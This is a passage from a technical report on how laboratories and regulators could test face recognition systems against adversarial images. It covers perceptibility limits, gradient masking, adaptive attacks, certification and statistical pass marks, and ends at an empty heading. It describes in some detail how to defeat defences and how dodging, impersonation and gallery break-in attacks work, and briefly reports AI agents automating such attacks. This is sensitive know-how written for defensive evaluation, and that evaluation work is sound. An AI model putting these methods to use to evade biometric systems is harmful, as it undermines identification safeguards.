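At a budget of 20, Bandits and Square succeeded equally often, but people could hardly detect Bandits' changes and almost always detected Square's. This is partly because Square always uses its full budget, while the other attacks stop once they succeed. But the size of the final change doesn't explain everything. People answered correctly 82% of the time for NES perturbations with an average L2 size of 9.1, but only 60% of the time for Square perturbations with an average of 10.0. With 100 images per setting, small differences in the table could be chance, but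 this 22-point difference is fairly large.

The changes seemed easier to spot in bright images with a lot of visible skin. *Face-Off* (2020), a study of perturbed face photographs with over 300 participants, found that people's reactions also depended on how much they cared about privacy.

The evidence on 8 levels in the maximum norm comes from other kinds of image. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested perturbations meant to fool AI models that interpret images. People who knew to look for changes flagged 27.4% of the altered images at 8 levels and 42% at 16. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference on a scale where 1 meant not visible, 2 visible and 3 annoying. The average rating was below 2 at up to 8 levels and above 2.5 at 16 and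 32.

These results make 8 levels a plausible rough limit for changes that most people overlook, but a regulator should repeat the experiment with faces. The new experiment would have to include the attack method as a variable, because some attacks are easier to notice than others at the same budget. In a second test in the 2026 study, all the images had a budget of 16 levels, and participants had to pick the half of the images that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from two others.

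Sen and colleagues tested whether the norms match human perception. Participants increased a change to a picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat until they could just notice it. Of these participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If a norm matched perception, every just-noticeable change to the same picture would have about the same size in that norm. For the macaw, people noticed a PGD perturbation at an average of about 2 levels, but they noticed a uniform shift of every value towards the middle of the range only at about 8.5.

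The cat picture is more relevant to faces. The researchers changed 288 of its red values, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. People noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 levels and the changes around the eyes at 37. No norm can account for this difference, because both patterns alter the same number of values and so have the same size in every norm at equal strength.

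Measures based on neural networks may do better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used LPIPS, which compares images by a network's internal responses to them, and found that it had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements across several kinds of attack. Sen and colleagues had rejected a network-based measure, but they asked whether one threshold fits all just-noticeable changes, which is a stricter requirement than correlation. LPIPS could be a useful second check on attacked images, but it would be risky as the only limit because an attacker could look for visible changes that produce only a small LPIPS difference.

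### Changes that norms don't capture

Some harmless changes are very large by these measures. Making a photograph 20 levels brighter exceeds a maximum-norm budget of 8 at nearly every pixel but would not look suspicious. Rotating a 112 by 112 crop by 2 degrees shifts the middle of each side by about 2 pixels. The rotation can change pixel values by 100 levels or more where a dark eyebrow meets light skin. Alignment should undo most of a rotation, so the test should rotate the photograph before alignment.

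Zhang and Sun fit such changes into the same framework by setting the distance to zero if the permitted transformation can produce the altered image, and above the budget if it can't. The specification then limits the transformation directly. Their published examples include glasses covering up to 7% of the image, patches covering up to 10% and head turns of up to 45 degrees.

The test should limit both the area and the position of patches and makeup, since a patch over the eyes hides more identifying detail than one of equal size on the cheek. For physical makeup and printed accessories, it should also limit colour, because a printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can display.

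Colour and texture edits can be very hard to see. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people saw an altered and an original picture together for three seconds and chose the one that looked realistic. They chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time for colour edits and 43.3% for texture edits, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For faces, participants in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) found lighting-based changes less noticeable than those made by two rival attacks. These attacks targeted face-swapping software, so the result doesn't show whether the changes would fool facial recognition.

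Generative models can also find more effective changes than a standard attack can. Deb and colleagues trained a generator against FaceNet, then tried its dodging images on two commercial systems. They compared each altered face with the original using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Attack | Success, system A | Success, system B | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
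| Trained generator | 83.0% | 60.7% | 0.95 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 32.5% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| PGD | 18.7% | 1.5% | 0.29 |
| Warping of facial landmarks | 8.9% | 5.1% | 0.82 |

The generator succeeded most often, even though it changed the images least, mainly by altering the eyebrows, eyes and nose. A laboratory that ran only PGD with a large budget would have thought system B was nearly immune. The warping attack was much weaker, so not every type of change outside the norms deserves the same testing effort.

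Generated edits that alter age or facial features can change a face so much that people struggle to match it too, as with Shapira and colleagues' largest edits. The natural limit for these edits is the largest change at which a panel of people can still match the altered face to the original at a stated rate.

### One budget, several budgets or a curve

Testing at a single perturbation budget is easy to explain, but it can hide a change in ranking. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the undefended ResNet50 was clearly better on clean pairs than a network adversarially trained with PGD. But it missed half of the same-person pairs at 1.59 levels, while the trained network didn't miss half until 10.34. The ranking reverses somewhere below 1.59 levels, so a buyer needs results for both clean and perturbed pairs.

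The ranking of defences can also change with the norm. Against the one-step gradient attack, random resizing and padding did slightly better than adversarial training in the L2 norm, with a median dodging budget of 4.50 levels compared with 4.14. In the maximum norm, random resizing and padding did much worse, with 8.00 levels compared with 12.94.

Developers can also train a system to do well at a fixed budget. Testing at several budgets makes this harder, and a full curve of results against budget makes it visible. A laboratory should therefore publish the curve and apply any pass mark at budgets that the specification names in advance.

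The permitted changes could then look like this, with numbers that a regulator would have to confirm in trials with faces:

| Type of change | Limit | Where to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Faint changes across the image | Maximum norm of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, plus the curve | Submitted photograph, after rounding |
| Concentrated changes | L2 norm divided by √n, at 1, 2 and 4 levels, plus the curve | Submitted photograph, after rounding |
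| Patches, glasses and makeup | Share of the face covered, permitted positions and printable colours | Digital simulation, then real people |
| Lighting, rotation and head pose | A stated range for each | Photograph before alignment |
| Edits by generative models | People still match the face at a stated rate | Submitted photograph |

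## How can a laboratory show that its attacks were strong enough?

Once a specification fixes the permitted changes, a laboratory has to search them for one that fools the system. If it finds one, anybody can confirm the weakness by running the saved image through the system. If it finds none, the system may be robust, or the laboratory may have searched badly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

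### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a system gives attacks such as PGD useless gradients even though damaging perturbations still exist.

Suppose a system rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before recognition. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD therefore leaves the image unchanged, and after 1,000 steps the tester records a failed attack. But an attacker allowed to change each value by up to 8 levels can raise 100 to 105, which the system rounds to 112. The attacker's change of 5 levels then reaches the network as a change of 16.

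To get around this, the attacker runs the image through the whole system, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if the rounding had not changed the image. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation.

Random defences mask gradients in another way, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. A third kind of masking occurs when a defence repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid computing gradients through the repeated part.

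Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all supposedly robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. These are three of their results on general images:

| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a coarse code for colour values) with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
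| PixelDefend (repairs the image with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The encoding had therefore weakened the network while appearing to strengthen it, because the developers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding defeated.

Yang and colleagues' face benchmark also tested random resizing and padding, which roughly tripled the change needed for dodging. A laboratory should credit a product with such a gain only if the attack averaged gradients over enough random draws of the resizing and padding.

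### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs after studying the complete defence. By 2020, nearly all papers on new defences included one, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using tools that were already well known. The defences' developers had often run too few steps, reused an attack designed for a different defence, or maximised a quantity that could be high without causing an error.

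One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image change the network's responses abruptly. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version after attacks of 20 to 40 steps with no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step, and after 100 steps accuracy was 0.16%.

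They also broke a detector for tampered images, which added noise to each image and raised an alarm if the network's scores shifted unusually. The detector reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. The researchers altered each image until its scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of a real image from another class. The altered images fooled the classifier every time and never set off the detector.

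An equivalent attack on face recognition would alter an image so that its embedding matches that of a genuine photograph of somebody else. The 2025 competition did not test its winning detector, BioLab-0, against such an attack, because the organisers used stored images that had not been designed to evade that detector.

### A standard set of attacks

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a minimum that anyone can run. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

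- Auto-PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far. It maximises the network's usual training error.
- A second version of Auto-PGD aims at nine wrong answers in turn. It uses an objective that ignores the overall scale of the network's scores, because an extremely confident network can otherwise produce gradients of zero.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
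- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The first three attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as a failure for the network if any of the four succeeds.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the developers' reported figures for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Using several attacks was essential because one network kept 89.5% accuracy against the first attack but fell to 0% against the second.

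But the standard set doesn't replace an adaptive attack. AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all defence with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack left it with 0.16%, though the two groups may have used different copies of the network. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.4% on its own, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.3%. The gradient attack should have been at least as strong, so this result should have prompted a closer look.

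AutoAttack's objectives compare scores for a fixed list of labels, so a laboratory has to replace those objectives before testing face recognition. It could use the similarity score for verification and, for a search, the gap between the right person's score and either the threshold or the best wrong candidate's score. It should attack the underlying similarity score rather than a displayed confidence percentage, which may barely change near 0 or 100.

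### Attacks and evaluation since 2025

AutoAttack is still in common use. For instance, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 images for each network. But Scionis, Melis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) that when a network keeps a high accuracy under AutoAttack, a tester can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

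Researchers selected combinations of attacks from a large pool of methods that search for the smallest change that causes an error, and limited the number of passes through the network. With 4,000 passes per image, their L2 combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. In the maximum norm, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13, so AutoAttack is still worth running.

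*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews other recent failures. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, collapse when testers compute the gradients correctly and run the defence enough times to account for its randomness. Even TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Yang and colleagues tested on faces, can mask gradients under some training settings. A laboratory therefore shouldn't exempt adversarially trained networks from its checks.

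AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences against adversarial perturbations. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified versions written as teaching exercises. Claude Sonnet 3.5 alone broke 13% of the real defences, and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so a laboratory should treat 37% as a minimum for what agents can do.

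The agents also cost little to run. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues put the cost at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Their best agent on real defences got 31 of the 51 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and completed an iterative attack on 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because they kept calling functions that the old version didn't contain. A product could likewise look robust only because the laboratory had trouble running it, so the provider should have to supply a working copy that computes gradients.

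Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they produced new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models. The paper argues that any defence should be tested with at least this kind of automated search.

A fixed list of attacks therefore becomes outdated faster than before, but going beyond it is also easier. The specification could require the list first, so that laboratories can compare products, followed by an agent search with a stated computing limit and then a human expert's attempt. The laboratory can check an agent's success by measuring the saved images and running them again. An agent's failure is weaker evidence, because the agent may have struggled with the code.

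### What to write into the test

These clauses would prevent the main errors found so far. The numbers are starting points that a regulator should check on face recognition systems:

| Setting | Suggested clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | At least 100, then keep doubling until success rises by less than 1 percentage point | The developers of k-winners-take-all stopped at 20 to 40 |
| Restarts | At least five random starting points for each pair | According to Tramèr and colleagues, repeated runs can often lower accuracy by 10% or more |
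| Objectives | At least two, including a match to a genuine photograph's embedding | A network can resist one objective completely and fail on another |
| Random defences | Average over at least 20 draws, then increase the number until the result settles | AutoAttack uses 20, but some defences may need far more |
| Parts without useful gradients | Keep them when running the system and replace them only when computing gradients | Rounding and compression can otherwise block the attack |
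| Random seeds | Fix them in advance, record them and repeat the test with new ones | Another laboratory can reproduce the run, and the spread shows how much depends on luck |
| Computing time | Report it, and allow several thousand steps where the attack is still improving | A slower attack doesn't make the system more robust |

Publishing the seeds after the test lets others repeat it without letting the provider prepare for it.

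A laboratory can rarely justify a weak test by citing computing time. At 7,566 passes per pair, 6,000 pairs would take about 45 million passes. One graphics processor would need about 25 hours to run them at the 500 passes per second assumed earlier.

For a white-box test, the laboratory should count a pair as defeated if any attack, objective or restart succeeds. This is stricter than the presentation-attack standard, which suggests applying the pass mark to the single best method. The stricter rule is justified because an attacker who has the model can try every method in advance and use only the image that works. The single best method is a fairer measure for attackers who can't check their results in advance.

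A test of a randomised system also needs a rule about repeated attempts. One defence in Tramèr and colleagues' study misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images at random, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the system made a mistake. At an error rate of 5% per try, at least one of 20 independent tries would succeed about 64% of the time. For some randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues applied a stricter measure, counting an attack only if it worked ten times out of ten. That measure suits a test of whether a suspect can escape every search. An impostor needs only one match, so a test of impersonation would count an attack if any of the repeated tries succeeded.

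### Checks on the attack itself

A laboratory can follow all these clauses and still have an error in its code. Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest an attack isn't working properly. Adapted to faces, they give the following checks:

| Check | Result that should stop the test |
|---|---|
| Compare one large step with many small ones | The single step succeeds more often |
| Compare white-box attacks with transferred and query-based ones | An attack with less information succeeds more often |
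| Try 100,000 random changes within the budget on a few pairs | Random changes succeed where gradients fail |
| Increase the budget | Success stays flat or falls |
| Allow a change of 128 levels for dodging and 255 for impersonation | Success stays well below 100% |

The last check works because a budget of 128 levels is enough to turn any picture into plain grey, which contains no face to recognise. A budget of 255 levels is enough to turn any picture into the target's enrolled photograph. If the attack still fails at these budgets, the attack is faulty and its failure is not evidence that the system is robust.

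One defence in Tramèr and colleagues' study was originally tested with an attack that could change each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to half the full range, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. The attack still didn't reduce accuracy to zero, so the defence's developers should have realised that it was faulty.

The second check would also have flagged the face paint pattern made with another network, which worked better against IResNet50 than the pattern made with IResNet50 itself. That wouldn't prove masking, since an optimiser can get stuck for other reasons, but it would justify more restarts.

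Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. The noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had shown no clear warning signs in its developers' evaluation.

### A reference system and comparison between laboratories

A regulator could also test the laboratories. Before assessing products, each laboratory would have to defeat a reference system with a known weakness, such as an ordinary face network with the rounding step described above placed in front of it. A laboratory that reported the system as robust would have to fix its methods before testing anything else.

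The reference set should include at least one system that withstands AutoAttack with its fixed settings but not an adaptive attack. Otherwise a laboratory could qualify by downloading the standard software. The 24 teaching exercises in AutoAdvExBench offer useful designs, but they don't involve face recognition, and they are public, so laboratories could look up the solutions. New, secret versions would be better.

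The set also needs an adversarially trained system that resists small changes. If a laboratory reports 100% success against it at a budget of 1 level, it has probably exceeded the budget or counted pairs that the system already got wrong. The organiser should therefore measure every submitted image itself.

Several laboratories could then attack the same product independently. Scionis and colleagues offer a suitable way to compare them. For each image x, they take the smallest damaging change found by any attack a in the pool:

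d*(x) = minₐ dₐ(x)

Here dₐ(x) is the size of the smallest change that attack a found. The curve of these minimum values is the attack frontier, the best result that any attack in the pool achieved. If the pool consists of laboratories instead of attacks, each laboratory can compare its own results with the frontier.

Suppose the participating laboratories' combined attacks defeat 80% of pairs at a budget of 2 levels, while laboratory A's attacks alone defeat 77% and laboratory B's defeat 41%. Laboratory B has missed about half of the weaknesses that the group found, so its past certificates should be reviewed. But the combined results show only the weaknesses that the participants found, and they may all have missed the same attack.

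### Guarantees instead of attacks

Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter a decision. The formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2 have this aim. According to ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods, formal methods can give guarantees but may leave some cases unsettled, while statistical methods can find counterexamples without guaranteeing that none exist when they find none.

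A laboratory can use a certificate to check how strong its attack was. Croce and Hein tested a network for handwritten digits that had a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% under attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so a better attack could have lowered the result by at most 0.64 percentage points.

Proofs become much harder for large networks. Zhang and Sun note that no known algorithm can quickly find the exact Lipschitz constant in every case, even for a two-layer network. Approximations often take minutes per image. Verification software can also contain bugs. Talluri describes a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs, so a laboratory should also test its verifier on networks with known weaknesses.

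Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a method of certification for the L2 norm. The system makes many copies of the image, adds independent, normally distributed noise to each and returns the most common decision. Let σ be the noise's standard deviation, p_A the probability of the most common decision and p_B that of the runner-up. No change with an L2 size below R can alter the result, where

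R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A comparison with one enrolled photograph has only two outcomes, match and no match, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The guarantee from randomized smoothing covers larger perturbations if the system tolerates more noise or gives the same answer more consistently under noise. It applies only if the product on sale uses smoothing. The guarantee means only that the decision is stable, so a laboratory should count a pair of images as certified only if the decision is also correct.

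### What smoothing could guarantee for a face

Suppose a 112 by 112 colour crop has values from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 (about 64 colour levels), and the system gives the same answer for 99% of noisy copies. Then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Dividing R by √37,632 gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.003, or about 0.76 colour levels.

The certificate would guarantee against changes about as large as those that defeat an ordinary ArcFace network half the time (0.79 levels in RobFR). To provide it, the system would have to recognise people through noise more than 80 times larger than those changes.

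This method falls far short of certifying the usual maximum-norm budget of 8 levels, which corresponds to an L2 size of 6.1 on this crop. Even if the system gave the same answer for each of 100,000 noisy copies, a laboratory could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least about 0.99993. The formula then gives R ≈ 3.8σ, so σ would have to be about 1.6 to cover 6.1. Noise that large exceeds the entire colour range and would leave almost nothing of the face to recognise.

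The method also requires a lot of computation. At 500 network runs per second, one decision using 100,000 copies would take more than three minutes. Using fewer copies would be faster but would support a smaller guarantee.

Results on other images are similar. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the limits certified by smoothing are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and smoothing adds substantial computing overhead. The face benchmarks described earlier measured resistance to attacks, not certified error rates, so they don't show how much accuracy a face recognition system would lose if smoothing added this much noise to its images.

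A certificate for one norm also covers very little outside that norm. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of 1, which already exceeds an L2 limit of 0.58, so a certificate with that limit gives no protection against stickers or patterned glasses. A small rotation can exceed the limit too. A maximum-norm certificate for changes of up to 8 levels wouldn't cover a sticker that changes a few values by 100.

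The guarantee also covers only changes to the image at the point where the system adds the noise. If the system adds it after alignment, a small change to the submitted photograph could make the face detector choose a different crop, and the new crop could differ from the old one by far more than R. A provider that wants credit for a certificate should have to state the certificate's norm and size and where in the system it applies, and the laboratory should still attack everything outside those limits.

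## What result should count as a pass, and how many trials does it take?

After the attacks, the laboratory knows what the system decided about each image before and after the change. To turn these decisions into a pass or fail, a specification must define which errors count, at which threshold, how many people the test needs and how many errors are too many.

### Three ways to measure the damage

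Most research papers report the attack success rate. The tester takes the pairs that the system decided correctly before the attack and counts the share that it decides wrongly afterwards. This keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count, but it can make an inaccurate system look good. Let f be the FNMR on unaltered images and a the success rate of a dodging attack. If the attacker leaves alone any image that already fails to match, then

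FNMR under attack = f + (1 − f) × a

Suppose system A normally misses 1% of same-person pairs and the attack works on 10% of the rest, so its FNMR under attack is 10.9%. System B normally misses 20% and the attack works on 5% of the rest, so its FNMR under attack is 24%. System B has the lower attack success rate but misses more than twice as many pairs under attack. The same calculation works for impersonation, with the FMR in place of the FNMR. A pass mark should therefore apply to the error rates under attack, and the attack success rate can show how much of the error the attack caused.

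The third measure is the smallest successful perturbation for each pair, recorded as zero for pairs that the system gets wrong without any perturbation. Researchers usually report the median, but a system with a median of 8 levels could still fail on a tenth of its pairs at 1 level, so a laboratory should also report the 5th and 10th percentiles.

### Why the threshold has to stay fixed

A provider that could choose a new threshold for each part of the test could pass both parts with a system that fails at least one of them at any single threshold. Suppose one attack raises a stranger's score to 0.45 and another lowers a wanted man's score to 0.42. At a threshold of 0.40, the impersonation succeeds and the dodging fails. At 0.50, the results are reversed. The provider could therefore pass the impersonation part at 0.50 and the dodging part at 0.40.

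The choice of threshold can greatly change an attack's success rate. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed faces that each match as many people as possible, for an attacker who knows nothing about the target and has only a few tries. With five tries against one open-source network, the attack matched 2.9% of the people in a test collection when the threshold gave an FMR of 0.1%, and 0.04% when the threshold for the same network gave an FMR of 0.001%.

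The equal error rate inherently has this problem, because its threshold is the point where the FMR and FNMR are equal. That point can move under attack, but an operator can't choose a new threshold for each attack. In the 2025 competition run by Tremoço and colleagues, the grid attack succeeded 71.1% of the time against the winning recognition system, but the system's equal error rate under that attack was 24.2%.

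The laboratory should therefore test unaltered images, dodging and impersonation at the deployed threshold. If customers can change the threshold, the laboratory should test impersonation at the most lenient setting they can choose and dodging at the strictest.

### Why dodging and impersonation need separate scores

An image that the system accepts as somebody else may still match the attacker. Suppose two people's embeddings are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. An embedding halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and has a similarity of 0.71 to both. At a threshold of 0.40, the system would accept an image with that embedding as either person.

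In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that impersonation images often fail to stop a system from recognising the attacker when the attack transfers. They computed the images on MobileFace, with a budget of 10 levels, and tried them on other networks. The images matched the intended victim 25.6% of the time on average, but they stopped the system from recognising the attacker only 2.2% of the time on IR152 and 18.2% on FaceNet. On MobileFace itself, they prevented recognition 99.2% of the time, so a white-box test would not have revealed this failure.

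The researchers then removed the smallest changes from each perturbation and used the freed pixels for dodging. This raised the dodging rates to 5.4% and 32.5% without reducing impersonation. Part of the apparent resistance to dodging therefore came from testing with an attack designed for impersonation. A laboratory should compute a separate attack for each goal, with its own pass mark.

### Searching a gallery instead of comparing a pair

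Article 15 covers face recognition mainly when it searches a gallery, but RobFR, TALFW and most other benchmarks compare pairs of faces. The samples can also be small, as when Tong and colleagues tested impersonation of open-set systems on 100 pairs.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines two error rates for identification. The false-positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the proportion of searches for people who aren't enrolled that return somebody. The false-negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the proportion of searches for enrolled people that don't return the right person among the first R candidates above the threshold T. N is the number of people enrolled, and R is the number of candidates the user examines.

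NIST distinguishes two ways of using a search. In identification mode, a high threshold keeps the candidate list very short, and usually empty if the person isn't enrolled. In investigation mode, the system always returns a list, and a trained examiner may look through dozens of faces. The most accurate algorithms differ between the two modes, so a laboratory should test the mode that customers will use.

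The mode also determines what counts as a successful attack. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (Saha and Sim, 2022) distinguishes impersonating a chosen person from "break-in", where matching anyone in the gallery is enough. It also defines full evasion, in which a person on a police watchlist avoids matching any record, including his own. For a live watchlist, the laboratory should count how often the search returns nobody and report wrong names separately, because a wanted man who matches another wanted man will still be stopped. For an investigation, dodging succeeds if the suspect's record isn't among the candidates the officer examines.

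A larger gallery helps the dodger in both modes. Suppose a perturbation lowers a suspect's score until one stranger in 10,000 scores higher than he does against his photograph. In a gallery of 100,000 people, about 10 strangers will rank ahead of him, so an officer who examines the top 50 candidates will still see him. If the gallery holds a million people, about 100 will rank ahead of him and the officer will miss him. In identification mode, the operator has to raise the threshold as the gallery grows to keep false alarms steady, so a smaller drop in score is enough to escape.

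For break-in, Paik and colleagues give a simple formula. If an attacker's set of images matches a randomly chosen person with probability ρ, the chance of matching at least one of N people is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

The formula treats the people in the gallery as independent draws from one population. The table applies it to the success rates Paik and colleagues measured on the open-source network with five tries. The stranger's tries are ordinary photographs, and the attacker's are computed faces.

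| People in gallery | Stranger, FMR 0.01% | Attacker, FMR 0.01% | Stranger, FMR 0.001% | Attacker, FMR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 36.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 42.3% | 98.8% | 9.5% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | almost 100% | 63.2% | 98.2% |

An attack that matches one person in 2,500, as in the last column, would look harmless in a test on pairs. But to keep that attacker's chance of a match no higher than 0.1%, the gallery could hold only two people. These faces are generated entirely by computer rather than by slightly altering photographs, but the arithmetic is the same for any attack. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports that 80 attack faces were enough to match more than 90% of 5,749 people.

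*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019), which sets accuracy rules for the EU's Entry/Exit System, already contains a practical way to measure both search errors. To measure false positives, the system searches with a traveller's biometrics but leaves the traveller's own record out of the gallery, so any match is wrong. To measure false negatives, it includes the record and checks whether the search returns it. A laboratory could run the first search with impersonation images and the second with dodging images.

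Both searches matter, because real searches often concern people who aren't enrolled. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that most academic research assumes everyone is in the gallery. It also links false arrests to searches whose top candidate was the wrong person.

However, the specification would need to define the FPIR more clearly than the decision does. The decision defines it as the share of returned matches that don't belong to the traveller. Suppose a camera checks 100,000 passers-by and raises 20 correct alerts and 20 false ones. The false-positive rate is about 0.02% as a share of searches but 50% as a share of returned matches.

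### When the system refuses an image

A system may refuse an image because a detector flags it as tampered with or because its quality seems too low. Whether the refusal defeats the attack depends on what happens next:

| What happens after a refusal | Dodging attack | Impersonation attack | Unaltered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surveillance system silently drops the face | Succeeds | Fails | A miss, if the person is enrolled |
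| An officer checks the face | Succeeds if the officer also misses the person | Succeeds if the officer accepts the match | Adds to the officer's workload |
| An applicant has to supply a new enrolment photograph | Fails for now | Fails for now | Costs the applicant another attempt |

The competition's winning detector, BioLab-0, missed 0.19% of attacked images. If a surveillance system silently dropped every face the detector flagged, 99.8% of dodging attacks would succeed. The detector also flagged 3.47% of clean images. If a search system that normally misses 1% of enrolled people dropped those images too, its miss rate would rise to about 4.4%, even with no attacker present.

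Sending flagged faces to an officer would help, and ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods allows a system to achieve robustness by handing control to an operator. But attacks will probably be rare. If 10 of 100,000 faces carried a perturbation, BioLab-0 would raise almost 350 alarms for each real one, and an officer might soon stop looking carefully. A test that gives credit for human review should therefore include the reviewers and make attacked images about as rare as they would be in use.

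### How many trials?

If a system resists every attack in a small test, that is only weak evidence that the attack rarely works. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance falls just below 5% at n = 299. A laboratory that sees no successful attacks in 299 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 1%.

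A test can also allow a few successes if it includes more trials. This table shows how many trials would support the same level of confidence:

| Success rate to rule out | No successes allowed | Up to 1 allowed | Up to 5 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 10,510 |

The smallest test in each row often fails good products. If an attack's true success rate were 0.5%, the product would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a successful attack. With 1,049 trials and up to five successful attacks allowed, it would pass about 57% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, the product would have about a 5% chance of passing either test.

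The pass mark should apply to the upper confidence bound, not the observed rate. With 20 successful attacks in 1,000 trials, the observed rate is 2%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.9%. That result would meet a limit of 3% but not one of 2.5%.

All these figures assume independent trials, and photographs of the same person aren't independent. Someone whose embedding lies close to a stranger's will be easy to attack in most of his pictures. If the test uses m images per person and the results for one person have a correlation of c, the number of trials is worth only

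effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

With 1,000 trials, 10 images per person and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent trials is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. If no attack succeeded, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 1.6%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would support. The laboratory needs more people, because more pictures of the same 100 would hardly help: at this correlation, they can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent trials.

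The correlation is unknown before the test, so the safest plan is to use one image per person for each attack goal. Five restarts of an attack on the same image count as one trial. If the laboratory has to reuse people, it can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing people at random from its results, keeping each person's images together, and recalculating the error rate each time. In a gallery search, all trials also share the same enrolled strangers, so the laboratory should repeat the test with different galleries.

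Very low rates can be based on only a few matches. When Paik and colleagues attacked Amazon's service at an FMR of 0.001% with five tries, they matched 0.014% of 10,572 faces, which is one or two faces. They report that this was 1.75 times the rate for random photographs, but with so few matches, the difference could easily be chance.

These bounds hold only for the attack the laboratory ran, on people and photographs like those in the test. Running more trials of a weak attack gives a more precise estimate of how often that attack succeeds, but it doesn't show how often a stronger attack would succeed.

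### Four kinds of pass mark

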